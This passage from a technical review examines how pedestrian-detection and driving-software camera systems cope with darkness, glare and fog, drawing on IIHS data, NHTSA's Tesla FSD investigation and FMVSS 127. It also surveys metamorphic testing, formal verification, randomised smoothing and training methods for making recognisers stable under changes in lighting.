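The records also can't show what a system detected. If a driver with AEB hits a pedestrian on an unlit road, the police report doesn't record whether the camera missed the person or the car recognised them too late to stop. People who drive cars with AEB may also differ from those who drive otherwise identical cars without it, particularly where buyers paid extra for the system.

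The weak performance in the dark matters because most pedestrian deaths happen at night. AAA cites a preliminary estimate of 7,318 pedestrian deaths in the United States in 2023, about 77% of them at night. If the system prevented 32% of daytime deaths and no night-time ones, it would prevent only about 7% of all pedestrian deaths. The true figure is probably higher, because some night-time deaths happen on lit roads, but it could easily be well below the 27% reduction in crashes.

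These records cover cars on the road by 2022, before the improvement that AAA measured. In a November 2026 announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) says that preliminary tests show 2025 models still have difficulty consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

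### Tesla's driving software in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA is also investigating crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) in which light or airborne particles impaired the car's cameras. FSD steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and FSD now relies entirely on cameras to detect the road and the traffic ahead.

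NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024, after reports of four crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA26002) on 18 March 2026. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the document opening that analysis, covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and lists nine crashes, with one person killed and one injured. The agency is analysing six more incidents that may be related.

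Nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles do not give a crash rate, because many of those vehicles may rarely use FSD and the risk depends on how far they drive with it in poor visibility. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would supply part of the distance data needed to calculate a crash rate.

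The alleged defect is in the part of FSD that should detect when the cameras cannot see well enough and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each of those, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, according to NHTSA's document closing the first stage of its investigation (2026).

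Tesla started developing an update to the warning system on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it.

In its July letter, the agency defines reduced visibility as conditions the vehicle "cannot clear", such as airborne particles or light sources that stop the software from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. It explains in a footnote that headlights may clear ordinary darkness, wipers may clear rain, and a change of exposure may deal with light shining into the camera. The definition therefore depends on whether the car can correct the problem, so the same low sun could count as reduced visibility for one camera but not for another.

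### Why a correct warning matters more here than a stable label

These crashes have more to do with lost visibility than with failed invariance. Where glare has saturated part of the frame, the image contains no information about a car there. Training a network on more images of glare might help it infer that a car is present, but not detect the car directly.

Fog removes information more gradually. The standard model of a foggy image is

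$$I(d) = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\left(1 - e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

where $J$ is the brightness an object would have in clear air, $A$ is the brightness of the fog, $\beta$ is the fog's density and $d$ is the distance. The difference in brightness between a car and its surroundings shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. Take $\beta = 0.03$ per metre, a fog in which a person can see about 100 metres. A difference of 100 pixel levels in clear air becomes 22 levels at 50 metres, 5 levels at 100 metres and 1 level at 150 metres.

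At 50 metres, the fog weakens contrast about as much as the strongest contrast edits on photographs, which many networks tolerate. A network that missed the car at this distance would lack invariance, because the car is still visible in the image. At 150 metres, sensor noise could easily hide a brightness difference of one level, and no classifier could reliably find the car in that frame. During a single approach through fog, the software can therefore miss the car at first because visibility is lost, and later, at close range, because it lacks invariance.

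The nine crashes may include both kinds. NHTSA's documents don't include the images or the distances, and a vehicle that FSD never detected might have been clearly visible to a person watching the same video. The agency has asked Tesla for the videos and for the greatest distances at which the cameras can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would help distinguish between the two explanations.

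The alleged defect is a missing or late warning. When the camera can't see, the software has to hand over control early enough for the driver to react. At 60 mph, a car covers about 40 metres in the 1.5 seconds that a driver might take to start braking, so an alert just before impact is useless. A test of label stability would not measure whether the driver is warned in time.

The threshold for the warning is a compromise, because if it is too sensitive, drivers get so many false alarms that they may ignore them, and the car may slow for no reason. NHTSA has asked Tesla for counts of correct and false detections, and for any trade-offs it observed when it reduced unnecessary braking. The agency also asked why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

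Two of the agency's other requests concern whether better cameras or other sensors would have helped. One is about "direct photon-counting", a new method that Tesla said in April 2025 eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software works from something close to RAW readings. If so, it could recover detail that the camera's later processing had discarded, but not detail in pixels that had saturated at the sensor. The agency has also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Radar doesn't depend on visible light, so it can often detect a vehicle that a camera can't because of fog or glare.

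NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to reply and asked whether it intends to recall vehicles over any of its changes. The agency has not concluded that the cars are defective, and an engineering analysis can end without a recall.

### What official tests require

Early safety ratings of pedestrian detection included little testing in the dark. In IIHS's *New ratings address pedestrian crashes* (2019), the 2018–19 CR-V and the 2019 Forester earned the highest rating, "superior", and the CX-5 earned the next one, "advanced". IIHS was still developing a night test in 2022, after its crash study found no benefit from pedestrian detection on unlit roads. Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, added night-time pedestrian tests in 2018.

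IIHS later rated day and night performance separately, and its current ratings emphasise night performance. The 2023 CR-V had an "advanced" night rating but hit the dummy in 84% of Kidd and Spivey's runs. The standard IIHS dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers, so a car can earn a good rating without being tested with reflective clothing, and that rating is evidently a poor guide to how the car performs with other outfits.

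The United States also has a legal standard, which NHTSA adopted in May 2024, requiring automatic emergency braking (AEB) on new cars and light trucks. The system must work for pedestrians at speeds up to about 45 mph, and in the official tests the car must not touch the mannequin. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the online federal code (eCFR), specifies the light and weather conditions for the tests.

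| Condition | What the standard specifies |
|---|---|
| Daylight tests | 2,000 lux or more |
| Dark tests | 0.2 lux or less, with low beams and high beams tested separately |
| Low sun | no daylight tests driving almost directly towards or away from it |
| Rain, fog, smoke | no tests |
| Tests with a vehicle ahead | daylight only |

The dark test is demanding. In the closest condition in the IIHS study, with black clothing, an unlit road and low beams, the CR-V did not slow, the CX-5 slowed by 30%, and only the Forester avoided contact.

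The standard includes no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that covers nearly all street lighting. Even allowing for the small number of runs, the CR-V's results for white clothing (0%, 95% and 62% as the light increased) are a reason not to assume that a car that passes at both ends will also pass in between. A few tests at 10 and 20 lux would check this directly.

The federal standard covers clothing in less detail than light. Its definition of the adult mannequin, which CustomsMobile reproduces, requires the appearance and radar reflection of an adult pedestrian. The general test conditions specify the temperature and wind and allow any phase of the moon, but they don't require tests with different clothing. A manufacturer could therefore comply with a system that fails to detect road workers at night.

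Carmakers have opposed FMVSS 127 since its adoption. In 2024 their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the standard, and in January 2025 it sued the agency (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The court has paused the case while the government reviews the rule.

Most manufacturers currently have until 1 September 2029 to comply with NHTSA's automatic emergency braking requirement. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving this deadline to 1 September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers, because the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The public has 60 days from the proposal's official publication to comment, and the 2029 date stands until the agency adopts a final change. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous to road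 users (quoted in Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

Even on its original timetable, the standard would not have addressed the conditions in the Tesla investigation. It applies to emergency braking, not to driving software such as FSD, and its tests exclude fog, low sun and any vehicle ahead in the dark. It requires the braking system to monitor itself continuously for malfunctions, including degradation "caused solely by sensor obstructions", and to show the driver a warning light. Mud on a camera clearly counts as an obstruction, but it is doubtful that fog or glare would, because in both cases the sensor itself is clean and working.

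## Generated tests and formal proofs of label stability

A track test needs a car, a dummy and a prepared road for every combination of light and clothing, so testers can try only a few. Software can generate tests by altering thousands of photographs overnight. These tests can find failures but can't rule them out. For some simple lighting changes that a formula describes, a mathematical proof can show that the label of a single image stays the same at every setting within a range.

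### Metamorphic testing

A metamorphic test checks a relation between two of a program's outputs, so it doesn't need the correct answer that somebody has to supply for an ordinary software test. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that calculates sines. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.3 can run the program on 1.3 and 1.3 + 2π. If the two results differ, the program has a fault.

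For a classifier $f$ and a lighting change $T$, the relation is $f(T(x)) = f(x)$. A test has four steps:

1. Choose an image. It needs no label, although a label shows whether a flip lost a correct answer or corrected a wrong one.
2. Apply a lighting change that should leave the category alone, such as halving the brightness.
3. Run the classifier on both versions and compare the outputs. A detector also has to put its boxes in nearly the same places.
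4. Check that the altered image is realistic and that the object is still recognisable. If it isn't, a changed label doesn't show that invariance failed.

The change in step 2 has to be strong enough to make the test non-trivial, but an alteration that destroys the category proves nothing about the model, as De Silva, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) note in *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems*. They tested 50 alteration techniques on systems that search for similar images, and used the VLM LLaVA to score the realism of the results, including their lighting. Simulated weather was among the techniques that caused the most failures while still looking plausible. They used only one strength per technique, so the ranking could change at other strengths.

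Using a model to check the realism of generated pictures saves labour, but it is especially risky for lighting because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have preferred the lighting in some generated pictures to that in real photographs.

### TigAug's tests of traffic-light detectors

Metamorphic testing of driving networks dates to at least 2018. DeepTest altered road scenes to test networks that choose a steering angle, and DeepRoad used a generative network to show scenes in different weather. *TigAug* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to traffic lights, using 12 alterations.

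| Family | Alterations | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | rain, snow, fog, lens flare | unchanged |
| Camera | overexposure, underexposure, motion blur | unchanged |
| Traffic light | swap red and green, move, add, rotate, shrink | changes to match |

The last row catches a detector that calls every light red, which would pass the tests in the other two rows. (When the software swaps the colours, it also flips the signal upside down, so that red stays at the top.)

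Lu and colleagues trained four detectors on two collections of street images, Bosch and LISA (from California). They compared the detectors' mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 1, on unaltered and altered test images. The figures for altered images are averages over the 12 alterations.

| Detector | LISA, unaltered | LISA, altered | Bosch, unaltered | Bosch, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
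| YOLOv5 | 0.615 | 0.422 | 0.283 | 0.163 |
| YOLOX | 0.624 | 0.426 | 0.220 | 0.156 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.459 | 0.212 | 0.155 | 0.081 |
| SSD | 0.315 | 0.168 | 0.057 | 0.037 |

The average fall was 39.8% of the original score. Rotating the signals caused the largest fall (63.9%), followed by motion blur (63.5%) and fog (50.3%), while shrinking caused the smallest (17.1%). The detectors missed lights, gave them the wrong colour, and reported the rear lights of cars as traffic lights.

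Lu and colleagues judged the relation by the score for a whole test set instead of image by image, so these scores don't give a flip rate. The exposure edits keep the hue, as ImageNet-C's brightness edit does, so they don't reproduce the colour shifts of real overexposure. None of the alterations changes the colour of the light on the scene.

Graduate students checked the altered LISA images for realism, which took two person-months, and rejected 27.9% on average. Rain, both exposure edits, motion blur and shrinking each produced fewer than 10% unnatural images, while the other seven alterations each produced between 32% and 56%. In many of the rejected snow and fog images, people couldn't see the lights either. Part of the drop in the detectors' scores in fog was therefore due to lost visibility, and the scores did fall less once the rejected images were removed.

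Lu and colleagues then retrained the detectors for one alteration at a time, adding a fifth of that alteration's training images. Scores on altered test images rose by 67.5% on average, and scores on unaltered images stayed about the same. A YOLOv5 trained on all 12 alterations at once scored 0.608 on the altered LISA images, almost matching the original model's score on unaltered ones. Generating an altered image took 0.88 seconds on average, and retraining on all 12 alterations took 36 hours.

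That recovery is impressive, but the training and test images were altered in the same ways at the same settings. It shows that a detector can learn to handle Photoshop's lens flare, though it is weaker evidence about low sun, which may affect a network quite differently.

TigAug's relations were written by hand. *AUTOMT* (Liang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) used language models to derive them from German and Californian traffic rules. For example, a car approaching an intersection should slow down if the software adds a red light to the scene. Image generators then made the altered scenes, which could include night, rain or fog. The method found up to 20.55% more violations than the methods it was compared with. However, it tests how the car drives, so a violation doesn't show whether recognition was at fault.

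### Designing a test plan

Testers who choose image edits for convenience can easily miss the lighting conditions that matter. A test plan for a system that recognises signs or safety clothing should cover the strength, colour and direction of the light and the state of the surface. Testers should vary each of these separately to see which one caused the label to change, and then vary them together.

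Testing fading and lighting separately can miss failures that occur only when they combine. The earlier rule labels a sign red if R/G exceeds 3, and the new red sign has a ratio of 6.0 under white light. If the sign fades until its green reflectance is 0.18, the ratio under white light falls to 3.33, and the sign is still labeled red. A new sign under slightly greenish light, with $e_R/e_G$ at 0.8, has a ratio of 4.8 and is also labeled red. But the faded sign under the greenish light has a ratio of 2.67, and the rule labels it orange.

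The four factors, with four settings each, give 256 combinations. Changing one factor at a time takes only 13 conditions, including the reference. Sixteen well-chosen combinations can cover every pair of settings from different factors, which would catch the faded sign. They may still miss failures that need three particular settings at once.

Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a similar grid for camera faults in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*. They list what can degrade an image, give each factor a few states, and remove combinations that can't occur. This leaves 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 combinations in five groups of factors. Combining the groups would give about 80 million, so some selection is unavoidable. The grid has only two states for low light, normal and high, which may be too few given the Honda CR-V's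 uneven track results. It also has no entry for the colour or direction of the light.

The results should include the flip rate for each condition and for the worst group of items, since an average can hide a serious problem. For example, if the labels of 20 out of 1,000 signs flip, the overall rate is 2%. But if 15 of those signs are among the 50 faded orange ones, the rate is 30% in that group and about 0.5% elsewhere. A low flip rate in a small group is also weak evidence of stability. If no labels flip in about 300 items, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, but with 50 items the limit is only about 6%. The test set should also include some images so dark or saturated that the right output is "cannot tell".

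The lamps, places and fabrics in the test must not appear in the training images. Splitting a collection photograph by photograph doesn't ensure this, because the same street lamp can light pictures in both sets. The tests also need repeating after every software update. Yousefizadeh and colleagues do this for complete driving systems by searching for scenes in which the old and new versions violate a relation to different degrees.

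### Proving stability under brightness and contrast

However many settings a tester tries, a harmful one may lie between them. A proof avoids this by treating the settings as continuous. The usual model of a brightness and contrast change replaces every pixel value $x$ with

$$x' = ax + b$$

where $a$ stretches or compresses the values and $b$ shifts them. Suppose a linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x + c$, a weighted sum of the pixels plus an offset, and answers "stop sign" when it is positive. After the change, the score is

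$$w \cdot x' + c = a\,(w \cdot x) + b \sum_i w_i + c$$

Suppose that $w \cdot x = 2.0$ for one image, the weights sum to −1.5, and the offset is −1.0. The score is then $2.0a - 1.5b - 1.0$, which is 1.0 for the unaltered image. Let $a$ range from 0.7 to 1.3 and $b$ from −0.1 to 0.1.

| | b = −0.1 | b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| a = 1.3 | 1.75 | 1.45 |

The lowest score is 0.25, so the label is "stop sign" for every setting in the range. Checking the four corners is enough because the score is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed and linear in $b$ when $a$ is fixed, so its minimum over the range occurs at a corner.

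If $a$ can fall to 0.5, the lowest score is 1.0 − 0.15 − 1.0 = −0.15, and the proof fails. Because the score is linear, this is also a real failure, and the label flips at $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$.

The range in this example is modest. With a gamma of 2.2, multiplying the stored values by 0.7 or 1.3 corresponds to 46% or 178% of the original light, which is about one step of exposure in each direction. A street at noon can easily be a hundred times brighter than the same street under lamps. Automatic exposure makes up much of that difference, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

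The corner argument fails under clipping. One counterexample uses two pixels with values 0.9 and 0.5, weights −10 and +10, an offset of 4.2, and $b = 0$.

| a | First pixel | Second pixel | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.55 | −0.2 |
| 1.3 | 1.00 (clipped) | 0.65 | 0.7 |

The score is positive at both ends of the range, but brightening the image by 10% flips the label. The first pixel lowers the score only until that pixel reaches its maximum, while the second keeps raising it, so the score is lowest partway through the range. Ignoring the clipping would be no safer in general, because if the bright pixels have positive weights, clipping reduces their contribution and the real score is lower than the formula predicts.

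Dividing the range of $a$ and $b$ wherever a pixel value begins to clip repairs the proof. The score is linear again within each piece, so checking its corners is enough. An 8-bit image has only 256 possible pixel values, and each can clip at the top or the bottom, so at most 512 lines divide the range, few enough for a computer to check every corner.

Coloured light needs three factors, one for each channel. For a linear score without clipping, the same argument works with eight corners (16 if $b$ varies too).

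### Bounds for deep networks

A deep network alternates weighted sums with simple nonlinear functions, usually $\max(0, z)$, which replaces negative values with zero. Its score is therefore not linear in $a$ and $b$, so checking only the corners of the range doesn't prove that the label stays the same throughout it.

The simplest remedy is to compute a lowest and a highest possible value at each layer. These bounds always hold but are often far too wide. For example, if two units both output $a$, which lies between 0.7 and 1.3, the method bounds their difference between −0.6 and 0.6, even though it is always zero. This excess width grows over many layers until the bounds are useless.

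Better methods bound each unit with straight-line functions of the inputs, so that shared terms can cancel. If $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$0 \le \max(0, z) \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

For $z$ between −1 and 3, the upper line is $0.75(z + 1)$. The program passes such lines through the network to get a lower bound on the margin between the leading label and each other label. If every bound is positive, this proves that the label is stable. If not, the label may still be stable, because the lines make the bounds loose. The program then splits the problem, for instance into $a$ below 1.0 and $a$ above it, and tries each part again with tighter lines. It can treat clipping as an extra layer, since $\min(1, z)$ equals $1 - \max(0, 1 - z)$.

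Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 such programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Mistakes in these programs matter because a false proof may go unnoticed, although anyone can check a claimed flip by running the network. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

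One of its benchmarks has 45 problems that use German traffic signs and three small networks. Each problem lets every pixel value change independently by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 levels out of 255. A proof at 15 levels would also cover a uniform shift of $b$ up to about 0.06, but it would not cover $a = 1.3$, which can raise a bright pixel by far more than 15 levels. A failed proof would be only weak evidence of a lighting problem, since the pattern that caused the failure might look like random speckle.

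For lighting, it makes more sense to treat $a$ and $b$ as the network's inputs, which leaves two numbers to vary instead of thousands. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) also reduces the number of inputs, by using compressed descriptions of brightened images. This made the problem about 600 times smaller than it would be with every pixel as an input.

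### Randomised smoothing

The guarantee in randomised smoothing comes from a vote. The program classifies many copies of the image, each with a random change in brightness, and outputs the most common label. If the light changes slightly, the new set of copies overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much.

For brightness alone, suppose the random shifts follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$ and the leading label wins a share $p$ of the votes. The winner is certain to stay the same for any shift $b$ with

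$$|b| < \tau\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share $p$ of the area to its left. With $\tau = 0.3$ and 95% of the votes, the guarantee reaches a shift of 0.49. With 80%, it reaches only 0.25.

The program can only estimate $p$ from a sample. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) used 100,000 copies of each image to compute a lower bound on $p$ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. The guarantee is probabilistic only because this bound could be wrong. If the bound is correct, the label holds for every shift in the range.

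They tested 500 ImageNet photographs and counted an image as certified only if its label was correct and guaranteed. They also searched for harmful settings for their own network and for an ordinary one that scored 74.4% on unaltered images.

| Allowed changes | Certified | Smoothed network under search | Ordinary network under search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
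| Brightness and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Brightness and contrast ±20%, with blur and shifts | 32.8% | 47.4% | 4.0% |

The true worst-case accuracy of the smoothed network lies between the first two columns of figures. For brightness, these two figures are almost equal. In the last row, about 15% of the images have neither a guarantee nor a known failure. Li and colleagues certified 82.4% of CIFAR-10 images under brightness and contrast changes of 40%, while two earlier methods that computed bounds certified 0% under changes of 30%.

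Later figures for brightness are no higher. *General Lipschitz* (2023) reports between 67% and 69% on ImageNet for three methods at the same strength. Other papers cover other changes, and *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) adds gamma correction. *GSmooth* (2022) covers changes where two in a row don't amount to a single change of the same kind, such as most kinds of blur, with lower certified accuracy.

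Clipping also violates the proof's assumption that two brightness shifts in a row equal one combined shift. If a pixel at 0.9 is brightened by 0.3, it clips at 1.0, and darkening it by 0.3 then gives 0.7 instead of the formula's 0.9. The guarantee therefore applies to the formula's unclipped values and may not hold for an overexposed photograph.

The computation required is a practical obstacle, because the vote is part of the classifier and a car would have to run one for every frame. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) show in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual samples can be enough, with little loss. If the usual number is 100,000, that would still mean at least 100 classifications per frame. They also extend randomized smoothing to models that answer in text, by sorting the answers into classes such as robot commands.

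### Changes without a simple formula

All these certified accuracies are for changes applied to the whole picture. A shadow darkens only part of it. The effect inside a known outline is a simple multiplication, but the outline can take endless forms, so proving stability for one shadow doesn't guarantee it for another. A highlight depends on the object's shape and gloss and on the lamp's position. Fading depends on the pigment, and dirt or rain can alter a sign differently at every point.

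Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) try to get round the missing formulas in *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*. They describe the change in words, for example with one text prompt for an ordinary photograph of a dish and another for a dark one. CLIP turns both prompts into embeddings, and the method rotates part of the image's embedding from the first towards the second. If $\varphi$ is the angle of rotation, the gap between the scores of two labels is

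$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ are known numbers for that image. Solving $m(\varphi) = 0$ gives the exact angles at which the label can change.

The proof is exact for the rotation, but real darkness may not move the embedding along the same path. To check, Yang and colleagues ordered real photographs by illumination and compared the predicted share of the path on which the label stayed the same with the share in the photographs. The prediction was off by an average of 0.0, 6.8 and 7.3 percentage points in three collections. The zero is weak evidence, because it can arise when the label never changes in either the prediction or the photographs. CLIP also ordered the photographs, so the check isn't fully independent. The method could help engineers find weak spots in a model, but its certificates don't cover physical changes in light.

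Metamorphic tests can include shadows, highlights and worn surfaces if someone can produce realistic images of them. The tests provide evidence about the cases tried but do not guarantee that the label is stable in others.

### What ISO 21448 asks for

ISO 21448, the international standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, was published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as camera software misreading a sign in low sun. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that could trigger such hazards, test the system under the known ones, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. The standard doesn't set a maximum flip rate or require metamorphic tests or proofs.

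Shahbeigi and colleagues object that ISO 21448 and similar guidance state that robustness is important but do not specify how to find the full range of degraded conditions. They suggest attaching a list of conditions to every performance requirement. One example requires a system to identify and correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away under all the listed conditions. The paper is a proposal that uses expert judgements for illustration and reports no tests of a real system.

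Writing requirements this way would at least let an assessor see omissions, such as the US braking standard's lack of tests under street lighting or with reflective clothing.

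## Which changes to training and input improve invariance

If a recogniser fails under certain lighting, engineers can change its training images, its training objective, or the form of its input images. Measuring the effect of one such change requires a comparison network that differs in nothing else, and test lighting that was absent from both networks' training. TigAug did not meet the second condition, because it tested its retrained detectors on the same image alterations used to retrain them. Most of the trials below also fail to meet one of these conditions, usually the second.

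### Training on more kinds of light

Photometric augmentation is the cheapest change. Each time a training image comes up, the program randomly alters its brightness, contrast or colour and keeps the label. If $T$ is a random alteration and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{T}\;\ell\big(f(T(x_j)),\, y_j\big)$$

over the $n$ training images, where $\mathbb{E}_T$ is the average over alterations. A feature that the alterations scramble stops being useful, so the network comes to rely on others. This needs no new photographs and very little extra computing.

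Lengyel, Garg and colleagues (2021) ran the clearest trial on real light in *Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation with a Physics Prior*. They built CODaN, the collection of day and night photographs that Otsuka and colleagues later used, and trained a ResNet-18 only on its 10,000 daytime training photographs. Without augmentation, the network correctly labelled 79.0% of new day photographs and 36.0% of night photographs. Randomly changing brightness, contrast, hue and saturation during training raised these figures to 80.4% and 48.3%, but the network still mislabelled about half of the night photographs.

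The alterations only approximate real changes in lighting. Colour jitter usually multiplies the three channels by different numbers. In *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images*, Punnappurath, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out that this is guaranteed to be right only for grey and white surfaces. They photographed scenes in a box with 390 different lights and trained a network with only 1,481 parameters to predict a full 3 × 3 matrix from the colours of the old and new light. Such a matrix mixes the channels, so it can also correct coloured surfaces. It still can't separate two orange paints that match under one lamp and differ under another, because it changes identical pixels in the same way. The researchers used their method to train camera software, so its value for recognition is unknown.

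Another option is to learn the alterations from photographs. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, train an image generator on two sets of unlabelled pictures, such as dark and bright signs, until it can turn one kind into the other. They call the result a model of natural variation, $G(x, \delta)$, where $\delta$ is a short list of numbers that sets how the image changes. The classifier then trains on the hardest version of each image:

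$$\min_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{\delta}\; \ell\big(f(G(x_j, \delta)),\, y_j\big)$$

Finding the exact setting that maximizes the loss would take too long. One variant of the method tries several random settings and keeps the one with the highest loss, and another follows the gradient towards a setting with high loss. A third trains on several random settings without searching for the worst.

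The researchers trained classifiers on dark photographs of German traffic signs and tested them on bright ones. Ordinary training gave 40.3% accuracy, and the three variants gave 50.4%, 64.8% and 48.3%. The later account in Robey's *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024) covers the ten largest sign classes and reports baselines of around 50% and gains of 10 to 20%.

The method's generator had trained on unlabelled bright photographs from the same collection, so the test lighting wasn't new to it, but the ordinary classifier hadn't used those photographs. The trial also omits an obvious comparison with a classifier trained on signs brightened by software. Robey and colleagues did test an augmentation method, AugMix, on brightened ImageNet pictures in 50 categories, where it scored 0.56%. Guessing would score 2%, so something probably went wrong in that comparison.

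Their transfer test is more convincing. They used a generator trained on German signs to alter signs from another collection, CURE-TSR. Neither the generator nor the classifier had trained on CURE-TSR's dark images, but accuracy on them rose from 47.6% to 73.0%. In a further test, the generator learned from mild haze and the classifier scored 70.1% on the heaviest haze. An ordinary classifier scored 47.5%, even though it had trained on labelled images with mild haze.

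The generator has to be well trained, though. When Robey and colleagues stopped training one after 10 steps, it produced noise and the classifier did no better than the baseline. Accuracy improved as they trained the generator for longer, up to 4,000 steps. An engineer therefore needs enough photographs in both kinds of light to train the generator well, but the photographs don't have to be labelled.

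### Changing what the training rewards

In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues proposed training a network to recognise the light as well as the scene, whereas augmentation trains it to ignore changes in the light. Their reasoning was that people seem to estimate the light in a scene and allow for it. They made their training images in a virtual house, using 102,197 viewpoints along a simulated camera's path. They rendered each view ten times, once under a default light and nine times under other skies.

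The network turns each image into a list of numbers. Training pulls together the lists of images that belong together and pushes the others apart. For an image with list $q$ and a partner with list $k$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(q, k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{b}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(q, k_b)/\tau\big)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine of the angle between two lists, $\tau$ is a constant and $b$ runs over a stored set of lists from other images. The loss is small when the partner is much closer than the rest.

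The method uses this formula for two losses. In the content loss, partners are images taken from nearly the same viewpoint under any lighting. In the lighting loss, they are images taken under the same lighting from any viewpoint. Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Seven-eighths of the network's final output is used for the content loss and the remaining eighth for the lighting loss. All the earlier layers are shared.

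The comparison network trained on the same renderings, including all ten lights, but with only the content loss, which isolates the effect of the lighting loss. Zhu and colleagues then tested both networks on ordinary photographs. For PASCAL VOC they fitted each network into an object detector, and for the other tests they trained a new last layer. The table gives averages and standard errors over three runs.

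| Test | Content loss only | Both losses |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1,000 kinds of object | 20.2 ± 0.1 | 21.7 ± 0.4 |
| ExDark, 12 kinds of object in poor light | 28.7 ± 0.4 | 28.9 ± 0.2 |
| ExDark, naming the kind of lighting | 50.1 ± 0.4 | 52.8 ± 0.2 |
| PASCAL VOC, detecting 20 kinds of object | 48.6 ± 0.1 | 48.9 ± 0.2 |

The scores are low because training on one virtual house prepares a model poorly for photographs of animals and vehicles. The 1.5-point gain on ImageNet is well outside the run-to-run error, but the gains in ExDark object recognition and in detection are not. ExDark is the test that matters most here because its photographs were taken in poor light.

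Using only the seven-eighths of the output devoted to content raised the ExDark object score to 29.9%, a point higher than with the lighting part included. The lighting loss may therefore have helped on dark photographs mainly by moving information about lighting out of the content part. On ImageNet, however, the content part alone scored 20.6%, barely above the comparison network, and most of the gain came from adding the lighting part back.

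The method adds no computation when the network is running, but it depends on rendered lighting. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the renderings with edits to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue and gamma, the gain shrank to between 0.4 and 0.5 points, within the run-to-run error. Devoting half of the output to lighting lowered ImageNet accuracy to 19.4%, below that of the comparison network. They did not test the trained networks on the same real object under two lights, so they could not measure a flip rate.

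LAMDA, a training method that MohajerAnsari and colleagues published in August 2026, rewards a classifier for agreeing with text, without any explicit reference to lighting. A vision-language model first describes the shape, colours, border and symbols of the training signs. A text encoder turns the descriptions of each category into a fixed list of numbers, and does the same for the category's name. One extra loss pulls the features of an image towards the description of its category. A second makes the classifier's scores reflect how similar the category names are, so an image of a 50 km/h sign should also score fairly high for 60 km/h. After training, the engineers discard the text components, so the classifier runs as fast as before.

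The table gives percent accuracy on German signs, first with ordinary training and then with LAMDA. The altered images come from the worst-case tests and have simulated light or shadow designed to mislead a different network.

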